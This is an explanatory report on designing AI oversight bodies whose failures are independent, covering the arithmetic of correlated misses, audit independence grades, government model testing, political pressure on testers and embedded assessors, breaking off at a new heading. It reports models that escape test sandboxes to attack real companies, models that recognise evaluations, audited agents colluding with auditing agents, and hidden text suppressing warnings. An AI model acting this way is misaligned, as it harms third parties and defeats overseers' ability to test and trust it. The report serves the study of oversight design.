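# Designing AI oversight bodies that fail independently

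## What it means for AI overseers to fail together

An AI oversight body is any organisation, public or private, that judges whether an AI system or its developer is safe enough. Several bodies often examine the same system, since one may catch faults that another misses. This works only to the extent that they miss different faults. Bodies that read the same documents, run the same tests or get their income from the same company will tend to miss the same fault, so four favourable reports may give the public little more assurance than one. Government testing, separate funding and whistleblower channels are among the institutional designs meant to prevent this.

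Developers' own safety teams usually see the most, and they answer to the company's managers. Government testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, evaluate models, often before release. Regulators, such as the enforcers of the European Union's AI Act, have legal powers over companies. Private evaluators work under contract or at a developer's invitation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of American laws on independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private evaluators that a government designates or licenses. California created such a scheme in September 2026, but it doesn't require developers to use an IVO. Outside researchers mostly study products already on the market.

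Much of what these bodies know comes from frontier companies, which build the most capable general-purpose systems. Kalkar and colleagues point out that these companies largely decide what evaluators assess, who runs the tests, who pays and what the public gets to read. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) sort outside assessments into four levels of assurance, according to how much the assessor must take on the company's word. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and judge the top two not yet feasible. By their account, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. If a company leaves something out of its account, every body that relies on that account can therefore miss it.

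### Separate bodies and shared causes

A miss is an oversight body's failure to detect a fault. A common cause is a single condition, such as shared evidence or a shared tool, that makes several bodies miss the same fault. A false alarm is a finding of a serious fault that does not exist, and separating overseers can make false alarms more common.

A case of failures with something close to a common cause came to light in the summer of 2026. Irregular, which runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers, had test environments that wrongly gave models access to the open internet, and models broke into real companies' systems during the tests. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company*). At Anthropic, the machines running its model Claude were open to the internet, although Claude had been told they were not (Martin,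 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). By September, Irregular was describing the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as a single issue, which it had reported to them in late July and which they disclosed separately (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

OpenAI's involvement is unclear. Pardesi and Dey describe an OpenAI breach in which an agent escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability, not a configuration error, and the accounts may concern different events. The fault was also in the test set-up rather than in a model that several overseers had wrongly cleared. Still, by Irregular's own account, four companies with four safety organisations depended on one contractor's environment, and having four organisations did not protect any of the companies from its defect.

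Government institutes that test AI models together can also fail together. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each of the ten members of an international network of government institutes did in the network's three published joint testing exercises. In every exercise, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of the three, although Australia ran independent tests in both of the later ones. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the scoring tools. The paper does not claim that this division of labour caused the unreliable scoring. But an error in a shared scorer affects everyone who relies on its scores, so a report that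 lists many institutes can rest on relatively few separate evaluations of the model.

Several oversight bodies can be legally independent and still fail together. Legal independence concerns ownership, management and money, but failing independently requires statistical independence. Two reviewers are statistically independent if a miss by one leaves the other's chance of missing unchanged. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) uses the example of the engineering standard IEEE 1012, which defines an independent verifier as one with technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer. Two organisations can meet that definition and still share blind spots because they license the same AI model or train their own models on the same public data.

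Ghanem treats independence as a property of a pair. The same verifier may be independent of one builder and closely correlated with another, and a person who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view has already lost some independence from it. To measure the effect, he proposes planting known faults that the builder had no part in, then dividing the rate at which the verifier misses the builder's own faults by the rate at which it misses the planted ones. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and anything above 1 indicates that the two fail together. He acknowledges that his central claim, that AI systems of one origin fail together when they build, defend and test software, is still a hypothesis.

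### The arithmetic of joint misses

The chance that several overseers all fail together depends heavily on how correlated their failures are. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety measures that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the measures add no protection. Dung and Mai are discussing techniques for making AI systems safe, but the same arithmetic applies to oversight bodies.

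Real reviewers fall somewhere between. Let reviewer A miss a fault with probability pA and reviewer B with probability pB, and let r be the correlation between their misses. Then

P(both miss) = pA·pB + r·√(pA(1−pA)·pB(1−pB))

The product pA·pB is what independence would give, and the rest is the price of missing together. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of faults. At r = 0 both miss 4%. At r = 0.5 both miss 12%, and at r = 1 both miss 20%, so that the second reviewer might as well have stayed at home. Put differently, at r = 0.5 a fault that has got past A has a 60% chance of getting past B, although B misses only 20% of faults overall. (If the two miss rates differ, r cannot reach 1, because both reviewers cannot miss more often than the better one misses alone.)

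For larger groups there is a formula from survey sampling, which Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply to auditors. If every pair among n reviewers has the same correlation r, then

effective number of reviewers = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is the number of fully independent reviewers the group is equivalent to. Four reviewers at r = 0.5 are equivalent to 1.6, and at that correlation no group, however large, is equivalent to more than 2. The formula describes how reliable the group's average verdict is, but it doesn't give the chance that every reviewer misses a fault. If each reviewer misses 20% of faults, raising 0.2 to the power of 1.6 gives 7.6%, but four reviewers with that correlation may all miss a little over 11% of faults, depending on where the correlation comes from.

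### Why removing a cause can beat adding a body

A correlation by itself gives the designer of an institution no hint of what to change. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a model from reliability engineering that does, at the price of a strong assumption. In this common-shock model a common cause occurs with probability c, and whenever it occurs every reviewer misses. The rest of the time each reviewer misses separately, with probability q. So

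P(one reviewer misses) = c + (1 − c)·q

P(all n reviewers miss) = c + (1 − c)·qⁿ

If c = 0.10 and q = 0.111, each reviewer still misses 20% of faults, and two together miss 11.1%. A third reviewer lowers this to 10.1%. Adding more reviewers can't lower it below 10%, because the common cause makes all of them miss that 10% of faults. Half of each reviewer's misses come from the common cause. This fraction is the common-cause share, which reliability engineers call the beta factor.

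Suppose there is money for only one improvement. Halving the probability of the common cause, from 0.10 to 0.05, lowers the chance that two reviewers both miss from 11.1% to 6.2%. Halving both reviewers' separate miss rates instead lowers it only to 10.3%. With a hundred more reviewers of the same sort, the chance that all of them miss is still 10%. This is the argument for decorrelation, which means changing institutions so that one body's misses are less predictive of the others'.

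Adding a new body can still help. A third reviewer who also misses 20% of faults, but is entirely outside the common cause, would bring the joint miss from 11.1% down to 2.2%, which is better than any of the options above. Adding a similar reviewer also helps when the common cause is small. At c = 0.01, with q adjusted so that each reviewer still misses 20%, a third reviewer of the same sort cuts the joint miss from 4.6% to 1.7%. The benefit of adding similar reviewers therefore depends on the size of the common-cause share, which Ghanem and Al-Bander say is unmeasured for AI auditors. The electronics safety standard IEC 61508 expects roughly 0.5% to 5% for diverse programmable equipment. The 50% in the example above is only an illustration.

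The floor is also less certain than the equations suggest. Reviewers' misses can be correlated even when the reviewers share no part, because some faults are hard for everybody. If difficulty varies smoothly from fault to fault, the same miss rates of 20% for one reviewer and 11.1% for two together are compatible with 7.7% for three and 2.4% for ten, with no floor. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore treat the floor as an upper bound, crediting the objection to Taiko Toeda, an outside reader who replicated their calculations. Data on pairs of reviewers cannot show which model is right, because the models' predictions differ only for three or more reviewers.

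The rate at which reviewers fail together seems likely to have a floor wherever a fault is certain to defeat a whole class of them, as a malicious instruction might if it works on every model of one family. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out a similar condition in the audited system itself, which is that recent models can detect that someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. This could mislead every oversight body that relies on behavioural tests, whoever funds it.

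### Three axes of independence

If independence comes in degrees, auditors can report how independent an audit was. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading each audit from 0 to 3 on three axes. Their proposal covers audits of AI agents, which are systems that use tools and act with little supervision. Some of the auditors are AI agents too.

The control axis covers who controls the auditor. Self-review gets 0, a second team in the same reporting line gets 1, an outside firm paid by the audited company gets 2, and an auditor appointed and paid by a third party, such as a regulator, gets 3. The components axis covers the technical parts that the auditor shares with the audited system. It runs from 0 for the same model and tools, through 2 for a model and tools from a different vendor, to 3 for no shared AI model at all. The evidence axis covers who could have altered the evidence. The system's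 own account of itself gets 0, logs under the provider's control get 1, and records that nobody can change afterwards without leaving a trace get 2. To get 3, the records must also be impossible to fabricate beforehand.

Evidence independence, in the full sense, is the degree to which the developer could neither have altered nor selected a body's evidence. The evidence axis covers only alteration, so a company that hands over genuine but carefully chosen records can score a 3. This is one reason Ghanem and Al-Bander also want every important record to include a statement of its scope, including what its makers excluded and why.

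An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its grades on three axes. The argument for this weakest-link rule assumes an adversary who wants an undeserved clean report. The adversary has to defeat only one axis, for example by rewriting the logs, and the auditor's strength on the other two would not help.

An auditor strong on two axes and weak on the third tests the rule. An auditor that is appointed by a regulator and uses entirely different technology, but reads logs that the provider controls, would get grades of 3, 3 and 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander model such a case, with an AI agent that checks invoices and is subject to four kinds of fault. In their model, the auditor finds all the duplicate invoices and 85.9% of the cases in which hidden text in a supplier's note suppresses a warning. It finds no case in which an operator rewrote the log or the audited agent secretly coordinated with an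 auditing agent, because the model assumes that only tamper-evident records would reveal either. An adversary would choose one of these two faults, so the worst-case detection rate is zero. An overall grade of 1 therefore seems about right, despite the high grades on the other two axes.

But an in-house team that uses different technology and tamper-evident records (1, 3 and 3) gets the same grade of 1, and in the model it surfaces at least 51.6% of every kind of fault. The grade reflects the team's weakness but not how much that weakness reduces the share of faults it surfaces. An outside firm that runs the audited company's own model family (2, 0 and 2) surfaces only 8.9% of the kind of fault it handles worst, despite its separate ownership.

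Ghanem and Al-Bander admit most of this, and ask auditors to publish all three grades. They defend the minimum mainly against averaging, which overstates an audit's worst-case assurance in 92.2% of the possible combinations of grades, compared with 26.6% for the minimum. Multiplying the grades predicts the worst case slightly better than either. Taking the minimum also assumes that a 2 on one axis is comparable with a 2 on another, but nobody has calibrated the scales against each other. And when faults arise by accident, no adversary picks the worst one. The regulator's auditor with the poor logs still finds a useful 46.5% of faults on average.

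None of these percentages is a measurement, including the paper's most quotable figure. That figure is that an internal audit using the provider's logs and a second agent from the audited agent's model family catches and reports 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. For this figure, Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed a common-cause share of 0.90, which leaves a 9.9% chance that the second agent catches what the audited agent missed, and a 0.6 chance that an internal team reports what it catches. The result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% over the parameter values they consider plausible, and it excludes anything the human auditors might find through their own testing.

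The axes do not cover every common cause. If the auditor and the developer start from the same mistaken specification, or share an expectation that the system is safe, an inventory of shared software will not include that problem. The table below lists the main common causes, the design meant to remove each, and the axis on which that design mainly acts.

| Common cause | Design | Axis |
|---|---|---|
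| The developer decides what outsiders may test | Governments run their own tests | Evidence |
| Evaluators see only what the company prepares for them | Embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company with access to its systems, records and staff | Evidence |
| Builders judge their own work | Independent validation by a team with the standing to force changes | Control |
| Overseers use the same models, benchmarks or scoring tools | Required diversity of method | Components |
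| The company under review picks and pays its reviewers | Separate selection and funding | Control |
| Staff move between overseers and the companies they oversee | Cooling-off periods, during which a person may not make that move or may not work on that company's cases | Control |
| Reviewers all expect the system to be safe | Review bodies whose task is to find faults | None |
| Managers decide which internal concerns reach outsiders | Protected whistleblower channels | Evidence |
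| Researchers need the developer's goodwill | Safe harbor, which protects good-faith researchers from legal action and account suspension, together with access to data | Control and evidence |

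## Governments running their own tests of frontier models

When a government tests an AI model itself, the developer no longer decides alone what outsiders examine. How much control the developer gives up depends on what it has to hand over, which can range from a company report to the model itself, which officials then run on a public supercomputer.

### A ladder of evidence

The weakest government check is to read the developer's own report. The developer chose the tests, ran them and decided which results to leave out, so a careful official can catch contradictions in the report but not omissions. Some early American testing was apparently only slightly stronger. A former federal official told CyberScoop, in *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, that when intelligence agencies looked at earlier models there was "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, which explained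 what they expected the models to do.

Rerunning the developer's tests is a stronger check, because it exposes invented or botched results. But the developer still chose the questions, the scoring rule and when a run stops, so repeating the tests faithfully reproduces any blind spots in those choices. The developer can also withhold tests that went badly.

A government can instead write its own tests and send them to the model through the developer's interface. The developer no longer controls the questions, but it still chooses which version of the model to offer and runs it on its own machines. It could in principle change the model's instructions or filters for the tester's account. It can also record every question, so the tests may not stay secret for long.

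A developer can also withhold part of a model's output from government testers. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. The testers could read the full chain of thought, the working a model writes out before it answers, for the three Anthropic models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 never mentioned that it might be in a test, but the testers caution that they saw less of its output than of the other models'. This result is therefore weaker evidence than the same result for an Anthropic model would have been.

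A government gets the strongest evidence by running the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on computers it controls. The developer can't watch the tests or change the model halfway through, and the testers can retrain the model to remove its refusals or study its internal workings. But the developer could still supply a different version from the one it sells, or withhold the software and tools that customers use with the model. Without them, the model may look weaker than it is. A government can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, because anyone can download them. AISI planned to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, once its weights were public.

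Britain could run such tests on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. It has 5,448 specialised chips, according to the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024) lists support for AISI's mission among the machine's requirements. According to the same paper, universities share the machine, and its need for full speed rules out some of the usual software barriers between users. A developer might therefore refuse to send its weights there, since it couldn't recall a stolen copy.

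Souly and colleagues' paper does not support the claim that AISI ran its sabotage tests on Isambard-AI. It never mentions the machine, and the testers' restricted view of GPT-5 suggests that they worked through an interface. AISI has used Isambard-AI for other research. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes a study by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute of how easily someone could corrupt a model by poisoning its training data. AISI also gave outside researchers time on the machine for *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026). Neither project shows AISI running the weights of a leading closed model. Evaluators who work inside a company can access some of the same internals without moving the weights, as the next section discusses.

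### When the product recognises the test

An official laboratory can own all of its instruments and still miss a fault if the product behaves differently under test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Researchers at West Virginia University, commissioned by the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, drove diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. In results published in May 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted nitrogen oxides at 15 to 35 times the American limit and a Passat at 5 to 20 times. Both cars had passed when tested on rollers in the California regulator's laboratory. Volkswagen's software used signals such as steering and speed to recognise the official test, and ran the emission controls in full only during that test.

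Any number of additional laboratories running that published cycle would also have missed the fault. The researchers, who were not government officials, caught it because they changed the test conditions. California's regulator then retested cars that Volkswagen said it had fixed, and found that they still emitted too much. It and the federal Environmental Protection Agency made clear that they would not approve the 2016 diesel models without an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015. Getting that admission probably took a regulator's power over sales, even though outsiders had supplied the evidence.

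AI testers face a similar problem, although here the model may learn to spot tests without any engineer intending it. To measure how well models can do this, Souly and colleagues collected records of AISI staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and built a simulated version of the tool. They showed models pairs of transcripts and asked which one came from a test. On everyday tasks the models did little better than guessing, and the best was right 62% of the time. They picked out the sabotage scenarios much more easily, often because the situations were more sensitive than anything in the staff's normal work.

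The models sometimes said, without being asked, that they might be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases when it answered without reasoning first and in 36.3% when it reasoned. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models, but they accept they might have missed a model that sabotages only when it is confident it won't be caught. Giving the government the weights would not solve this, because the model could also recognise a test run on government computers.

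More realistic tests can also be more dangerous. AISI runs its cyber tests with open internet access and some safety filters off to see what an attacker could do with a model. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026. Agents under test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Realistic government tests therefore need strong containment, which moving tests from a company to the state does not provide.

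### Independent calculations in nuclear licensing

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is an example of a government body with its own tools for checking companies' calculations. A company that wants to build a reactor submits calculations of how the plant would behave in an accident. For important accidents, the commission's staff often repeat the calculation with the commission's own computer codes, which is called a confirmatory analysis. These codes include TRACE, which models the flow of coolant and heat, and MELCOR, which models accidents in which the fuel melts. If the results differ by much, the staff ask the applicant to explain, and the applicant can't get a licence until it has satisfied them.

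Using a separate code is better than rerunning the applicant's, since a programming error in the applicant's code would not affect the commission's result. Some common causes of error remain. The staff build their model of the plant from the applicant's design data, so a mistake in the data can cause errors in both analyses. Both sides also check their codes against many of the same experiments. Some of the codes are also related. TRACE, the commission's code, took over the functions of several older codes, including RELAP5, and some reactor vendors' codes were developed from RELAP5.

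AI testing is less independent of developers than the phrase "the government's own tests" implies. In the sabotage tests, AISI used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play the human users and simulate the results of the tested model's actions. Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the four models under test. AISI built its set-up on Petri, an open-source testing tool that Anthropic released. AISI staff designed the scenarios and checked transcripts by hand, and they found that the automated judge's reports of sabotage were false alarms. But a blind spot in Sonnet 4.5 could have affected both the test and the model being tested, a risk that a regulator avoids by keeping its own codes.

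Two evaluations of an AI model can give different results without either containing an error, because the result depends on how the testers let the model work. In nuclear engineering, by contrast, if two simulation codes predict different fuel temperatures, at least one is wrong, and an experiment may show which.

### How the computing budget changes the answer

Testers also choose how long to let a model work on a task. They usually limit the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and stop the run when it reaches the limit. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that tests with low limits understate what recent models can do, particularly in hacking.

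*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, two of which concern cybersecurity. One contains 71 exercises in which the model has to break into a system to find a piece of hidden text. Ten models attempted it, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The other is a single simulated attack with 32 stages, called The Last Ones, which five models attempted with up to 100 million tokens. Each model had five separate attempts at every task. Within an attempt, it could keep submitting answers and was told each time whether it had succeeded. When a run grew too long for the model's context window, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary.

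Models solved around 8% of the short cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated each model's time horizon, defined here as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, increasing the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised this estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14.

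The limit also affects how fast the field appears to move. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. The Decoder's article *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* describes this as a doubling every 40 to 50 days instead of every 67 to 91.

The direction of the effect seems well supported, but its size is less certain. McFadyen and colleagues took the cyber results from earlier AISI tests rather than from their controlled experiment, and The Last Ones is only one task. The estimate of 14 hours comes from a curve fitted to the results, and AISI has acknowledged that its short tasks can barely measure the latest models. Telling a model when it has succeeded also helps it, though a real attacker would usually know when they had got into a system. Extra computing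 does not always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

If a developer, a private evaluator and two governments all stop their tests at 2.5 million tokens, all four will underrate the same model for the same reason, even if each wrote its own questions. AISI uses a cap because the models otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon, and because a fixed cap lets it compare models. It still used the 2.5-million limit later in July to compare open-weight and closed models. That seems reasonable for ranking models, but a regulator who wants to know the worst that a well-funded attacker could do needs tests with higher token budgets.

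AISI now tests at several budgets and has warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", which MLex quoted in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Underfunded testers are therefore likely to miss more, and likely to miss the same things as each other.

### What a government tester needs

Besides computing power, a tester needs access to the model, preferably before release, and staff who could otherwise earn far more at the companies. (The section on cooling-off rules covers that competition.) It needs test questions that the developer has never seen, because a model may have learned the answers to known ones in training. It also needs legal power to act when a company refuses access or ignores a finding, and the freedom to publish its results so that other overseers can check or build on them.

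The British, American and European bodies have different strengths. The British figures in the table come from AISI itself. Most of the American figures come from FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026.

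| | UK: AISI | US: CAISI, now CAISSI | EU: AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £66m a year | $10m in fiscal 2026, plus a loan | About €9m offered in 2025 for outside technical help |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Under a third of AISI's total | Over 125 in 2025, for all its tasks |
| Access to models | Voluntary, often before release | Voluntary, often before release | Can demand it |
| Power over a release | None | None | Can seek restriction or withdrawal, backed by fines |

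AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing programmes. In April 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the government would invest up to £2 billion in public computing by 2030 (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). This access helps AISI with open-weight models and with its own research. It helps much less with closed models that AISI reaches through an interface, since those run on computers the developer owns or rents.

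As Rost points out, AISI has no legal power to compel a company to disclose anything, demand changes to a model or block a release, so a company that dislikes its tests can stop cooperating. Rost adds that some models now perform beyond the expertise of the people who evaluate them, a problem that more money would only partly solve.

The American centre has the same legal weakness and much less money, but it had still completed over 40 evaluations by May 2026. Transformer calculates that AISI has almost six times the centre's funding if half of the centre's two-year $10 million loan is counted as income, and the gap is wider without the loan. A bill before the House of Representatives would give the centre $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, and he offered, then withdrew, an amendment for that sum. At a later House hearing, Michael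 Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that the centre could use more resources and that the experts it needs are hard to recruit.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power that both of them lack. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model when its documents are not enough to tell whether the developer complies with the Act. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Act does not mention model weights here, so a company might contest a demand for them. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

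The AI Office may struggle to use its power to evaluate models often. Only some of its staff could run a technical evaluation, and the staff also write guidance, coordinate national authorities and support European AI companies. The Act lets the Commission appoint outside experts, and in 2025 it sought contractors to help assess risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. If those contractors also work for developers or for AISI, the Commission's evaluation could use the same tools as theirs and miss the same problems, even though it is legally separate. The power is too new to have a track record.

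### Whether a second tester finds more

A second government tester is worth paying for if it finds faults that others miss. Transformer concludes that AISI routinely finds weaknesses that other government agencies overlook, and it offers some evidence for this. OpenAI's safety reports for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

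AISI probably added something to internal testing, because the companies would have had less reason to credit it if their own teams had already found those vulnerabilities. The comparison with CAISI is weaker. Developers wrote the reports and chose what to mention, so an absence from the list doesn't prove that CAISI missed something. CAISI may have found faults and described them privately, tested a different version, or had less time.

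A tester's conclusions can depend on which version of a model it receives. McFadyen and colleagues note that AISI received two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and the later one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. A tester that saw only the earlier version could have reached a milder conclusion without making any mistake. Measuring how often two governments miss the same fault would require giving both the same version and comparing everything they found, including faults that only one of them reported. Planting faults, as Ghanem proposes, would be one way to do this. Transformer's comparison and developers' lists of credits fall far short of such a test.

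### Politics as a common cause

Government testers do not depend on developers' fees, but they do answer to politicians. A single political decision can stop a tester from reporting, and every regulator, company and researcher who relied on its reports then loses the same evidence. The American centre's experience in 2026 is a good reason to take this risk seriously.

In April the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, within days of his appointment. In May the Commerce Department, which houses the centre, deleted details of agreements to test models from Google, xAI and Microsoft from its website (Reuters, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times, reports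 that in June officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing assessments while the government implemented a new executive order. The centre continued to test models internally.

That account rests on unnamed sources, and the halt was not complete. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on an American government website after the model's release in July. But Kimi K3 is Chinese, so the assessment is weak evidence of whether the centre could still publish an unwelcome finding about an American company.

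According to a November Associated Press article, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article's sources are two former officials who spoke anonymously. The centre had no permanent director, and in August members of Congress had begun asking why its reports had stopped. Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money.

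Two other events are less directly relevant to the centre. Wang (2026) reports in *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* that the Commerce Department cut a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy in August. The immediate dispute was about the census, but the centre is part of the same department. The Information reports in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the National Cyber Director's office declined to hand over key documents about the government's voluntary testing scheme, despite an earlier agreement with a non-profit group that had sued for them.

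Political officials could choose the centre's leader, stop most of its reports and, if the Associated Press's sources are right, draw its staff closer to the president. Those powers are enough to make an independent finding useless to everybody else, although none of this shows that anyone changed a test result.

Political pressure could also lead a tester to raise false alarms about a disfavoured company's model. The Wall Street Journal reported that some officials traced the director's removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. According to Transformer, the later export controls on Anthropic's models resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, in which the centre's tests seem to have had little influence. A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would spread the risk further by having the centre license independent verification organizations, because whoever controlled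 the centre could then influence all of them.

Britain has avoided such a dispute so far, but this owes more to custom than to legal safeguards. Ministers set up AISI without legislation, and its mandate shifted twice in 15 months, according to Rost. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer counts such ties among AISI's strengths, although critics in Washington fear similar closeness. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* reports that a senior official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which AISI is part of, wants Britain to be the easiest country in which to deploy foreign models. A minister with that aim might not welcome an unfavourable AISI report.

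Statutory independence is the usual remedy. The House bill would write the American centre into law, which would make it harder to abolish. But it would leave the centre inside the Commerce Department, whose mission is economic growth, and would only order a study of whether to move it. A statute can offer stronger protection. For example, the law allows a president to remove a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Yet President Trump dismissed one member, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, and Hanson said he was dismissed without cause. So a statute discourages interference, but perhaps not enough to prevent it.

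A duty to publish would deal more directly with what happened in June 2026. Congress or Parliament could require a tester to release its findings within a fixed time, with dangerous details in a secret annex for legislators. They could also require the tester to list every evaluation when it begins, so that a missing report would be noticeable. Officials could still steer the tester away from awkward tests. They would also have an easy excuse to move findings into the annex, because much of the subject matter is dangerous.

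Having several national testers is the more convincing reply. AISI kept publishing through the summer of 2026 while most of the American centre's reports stopped, so anyone who followed both still had AISI's work. AISI also lists a joint statement with Germany, dated 30 June 2026, on cooperation over advanced AI. The testers would have to stay separate in practice, because joint exercises can bring back shared tools and errors, which the section on different methods discusses.

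Most of the leading developers are American, and AISI sees their models before release only because they agree to it. The American government has used export controls on AI models before, and it could perhaps use them to keep a new model from foreign testers. The European Commission's power to demand access is some protection, since a developer that sells in Europe can't decline. But that power covers only models on the European market, and a developer under an American export ban could keep its model off that market.

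## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

A government that holds a model's weights can test the model thoroughly, but it can't see how the developer trained the model, what the developer's staff use it for, or whether anyone there would notice if it misbehaved. That evidence exists only inside the company. Evaluators who stay outside keep their independence but see only what the company shares. Embedded assessors work inside the company, which gives them access to more evidence at the expense of some independence.

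*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, starts from how developers use AI agents internally to write code, run experiments and help train other models, sometimes with fewer restrictions than customers' agents have. A developer could copy these systems for outsiders to test, but the outsiders would struggle to check that the copy was accurate, and the originals change constantly. Tests of the finished model can also miss faults, because a tendency to deceive may appear during training and no longer be visible by release.

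Letting assessors work on site can also be safer for the company than giving them remote access, since thieves can steal remote login credentials. Assessors can use company laptops in a locked room, much as European Central Bank inspectors do at banks.

### GovAI's seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues set out seven choices that a developer and its assessors have to make, and recommend an answer to each.

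| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do assessors examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents, limits on what those agents can reach, and whether models behave as their developers intend | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather evidence? | Through systems, staff and documents | All three, with the same access as staff who do similar work, and a reason for every refusal |
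| How long do they stay? | For a fixed period, until the work is done, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do assessments happen? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | All agreed beforehand, with editorial control for the assessors |
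| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions and a published reply from the company |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, the board, or a government | The senior employee, then the board |

They prefer a continuous presence because findings go out of date as a company changes its models and monitoring. A continuous presence also gives the developer less control over the timing of assessments. A company that decides when to invite assessors may invite them when it expects favorable findings, and a scheduled visit gives it time to tidy its documents. American regulators already keep at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant and permanent teams at the largest banks.

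Assessors who work beside the same people for a long time may become less independent of them. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating assessors, or having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings. But rotation requires new people to keep learning the company's systems, and few organisations have enough qualified staff for that.

The recommendations on escalation are more cautious. Charnock and colleagues eventually want assessors to have a route to government, but their initial proposal omits it, partly because companies might refuse to take part. If a board ignored a serious warning, assessors could still publish it, but they would have no agreed way to take the unredacted evidence to a regulator. Overall, the paper's recommendations rest mainly on reasoning and on practice in other industries. When Charnock and colleagues published it in September 2026, they could draw on only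 two short embedded assessments of AI companies.

### A report on four companies

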